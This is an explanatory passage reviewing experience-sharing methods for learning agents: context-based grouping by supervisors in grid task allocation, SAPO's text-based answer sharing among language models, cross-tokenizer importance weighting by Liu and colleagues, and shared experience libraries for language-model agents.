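Garant and colleagues studied agents that learn and interact at the same time. The agents sit on a grid and either process the tasks they receive or pass them to a neighbour. If tasks arrive at the edge of the grid, agents there should pass them inwards and central agents should accept them. If tasks arrive in the centre, the reverse is true. Identical agents therefore need different policies depending on where they are and what their neighbours do.

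Agents called supervisors decide who should share with whom, in four steps:

1. Every $K$ steps, each agent sends its recent transitions to its supervisor.
2. The supervisor summarises each agent's situation, or context, in a few averages: its load relative to its neighbours', and how fast tasks reach its neighbourhood from outside and from other agents.
3. It groups agents with similar contexts, partly at random.
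4. It sends each agent the transitions of the others in its group, and the agents learn from them off-policy.

The supervisors compare contexts instead of policies or Q-values because policies and Q-values are unreliable until an agent has enough experience, and because a game can have several equally good policies. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures differences relative to their usual spread and accounts for correlations. For example, two agents might differ by 2 in load, which has a standard deviation of 4, and by 0.2 in the rate of new tasks, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. If load and task rate are uncorrelated, the distance is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.1$, almost entirely because of the task rate.

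Garant and colleagues measured the total extra time tasks took during training, compared with the best level any method reached. With 100 agents, sharing cut this total by nearly half under one supervisor and by more than 25% under nine supervisors, each of which could match only about ten agents. With nine supervisors, the advantage of sharing grew from roughly 30% with 100 agents to 40% with 729, probably because each supervisor had more agents to choose from.

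The benefit depended on the quality of the similarity check. When the researchers added enough noise to make the contexts uninformative, sharing was as likely to double the total as to halve it. Longer reporting intervals also made sharing less effective, because an agent's situation could change within an interval and its transitions then came from several contexts.

Advice does not need such a check to keep the student's data accurate, which supports Souza and colleagues' view. But an adviser in a different context can still repeatedly recommend the wrong action, so it would help to choose advisers by context too.

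### Language models

Language models often differ in size, training and vocabulary, but they can all read text. *Sharing is Caring* presents SAPO, a method developed at the company Gensyn in which models send one another questions and answers as plain text. Each receiver converts the text into its own tokens, scores the answers with its own reward rule and trains on them as if it had written them. It needs no access to the other models' weights.

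Because each receiver does its own scoring, the models can even have different goals. The developers describe a group of image generators in which some models scored images only on beauty and others only on how well they matched their descriptions. The resulting models' images did well on both measures.

The main experiment tested a much simpler case, in which eight copies of one model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on reasoning puzzles for 2,000 rounds. An even mix of a model's own answers and other models' answers did best, with a total reward 94% higher than the 562 reached without sharing. When three-quarters of the answers came from other models, performance swung up and down as the models learned and forgot.

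Part of the gain may come from selecting which questions to train on. Training compares each answer with the average of eight answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question if all eight are wrong. For a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts, this happens 92% of the time. Models that shared experience removed such questions from the common pool before drawing from it, while models that trained alone had to use every question they were given. The experiment did not include a lone model that could discard uninformative questions.

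The developers also ran a public demonstration, in which thousands of volunteers trained various models on their own computers. Models of the same type as in the main experiment did significantly better with sharing after about 175 rounds. A stronger model with 0.6 billion parameters did equally well with and without sharing. The developers suspect it gained nothing because the demonstration drew answers at random, including many that carried no useful signal. Volunteers chose what to run and could join or leave, so this was not a controlled comparison of different models learning together.

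Training a model on another model's answers as if they were its own is riskier when the models differ. Liu and colleagues tested this with their two small models, one specialised in mathematics. When both models trained on all of each other's answers without importance weights to correct for which model wrote them, the specialist's final accuracy was 58%, compared with 69% with the weights. The other model's accuracy peaked near 54% and then fell to 46%.

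The correction is difficult if the models divide text differently. One may split "algorithm" into three tokens and another into two, so the sender's probabilities don't line up with the receiver's tokens. Liu and colleagues sum the sender's log probabilities over each word and divide the total equally among the receiver's tokens. If the sender's three log probabilities are −0.1, −0.3 and −0.2, each of the receiver's two tokens gets −0.3. This preserves the probability of the whole word, but the equal split among its tokens is only a guess.

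Their most successful method, in which a model that fails a problem trains on one correct answer from another, needs no such probabilities. It brought the largest gains to the pair with no common vocabulary, Llama and Ministral models with about 3 billion parameters each. On several sets of test questions, they scored 10 to 30 percentage points higher than models trained separately. A pair of Qwen and Phi models gained only 2 to 3 points on two of the sets. Each result comes from a single run. The tests also marked correct answers in the wrong format as wrong, so the models may have learned formatting from each other as well as reasoning. Similarly, a separate reward for correct formatting was dropped from SAPO because the format spread through the group almost immediately.

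The timing of the exchange also mattered. When Liu and colleagues trained two models separately and only then taught each one the other's correct answers, the models scored 8.1 and 6.9 points lower than they had after separate training. Sharing during training instead put them 1.0 and 3.8 points above separate training. In the late exchange, the models trained on each other's answers even to problems they could already solve, and no longer practised on their own.

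Other recent systems share experience without any training. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built a shared library of successful attempts by 35 to 37 different language-model agents at household tasks in a text game and tasks on websites. At each step, an agent can search the library for attempts that reached a similar point and read what the other agent did next. A second program ranks the results by how much they are likely to help the searching agent, based partly on which agent produced them.

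Agents that used the library completed more tasks in fewer steps. Both weaker and stronger agents benefited, and the gains increased as the library grew. The test tasks were not in the library, but some had similar room layouts to tasks that were, or used the same websites.

Sharing through the library lies between experience sharing and advice. The library records what agents saw and did, but an agent uses these records only to choose its next actions. Its weights don't change, so it would lose the benefit if it lost access to the library. The agent also doesn't learn from failures, and Kim and colleagues leave that to future work.

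*XferAgent* (2026) likewise lets different language-model agents reuse one another's experience as text, and it outperformed methods in which agents relied on their own memories. Before an agent shares an experience, the system removes task-specific details, which makes the text useful to more agents and reveals less about the sender's work. The system does not formally guarantee privacy.
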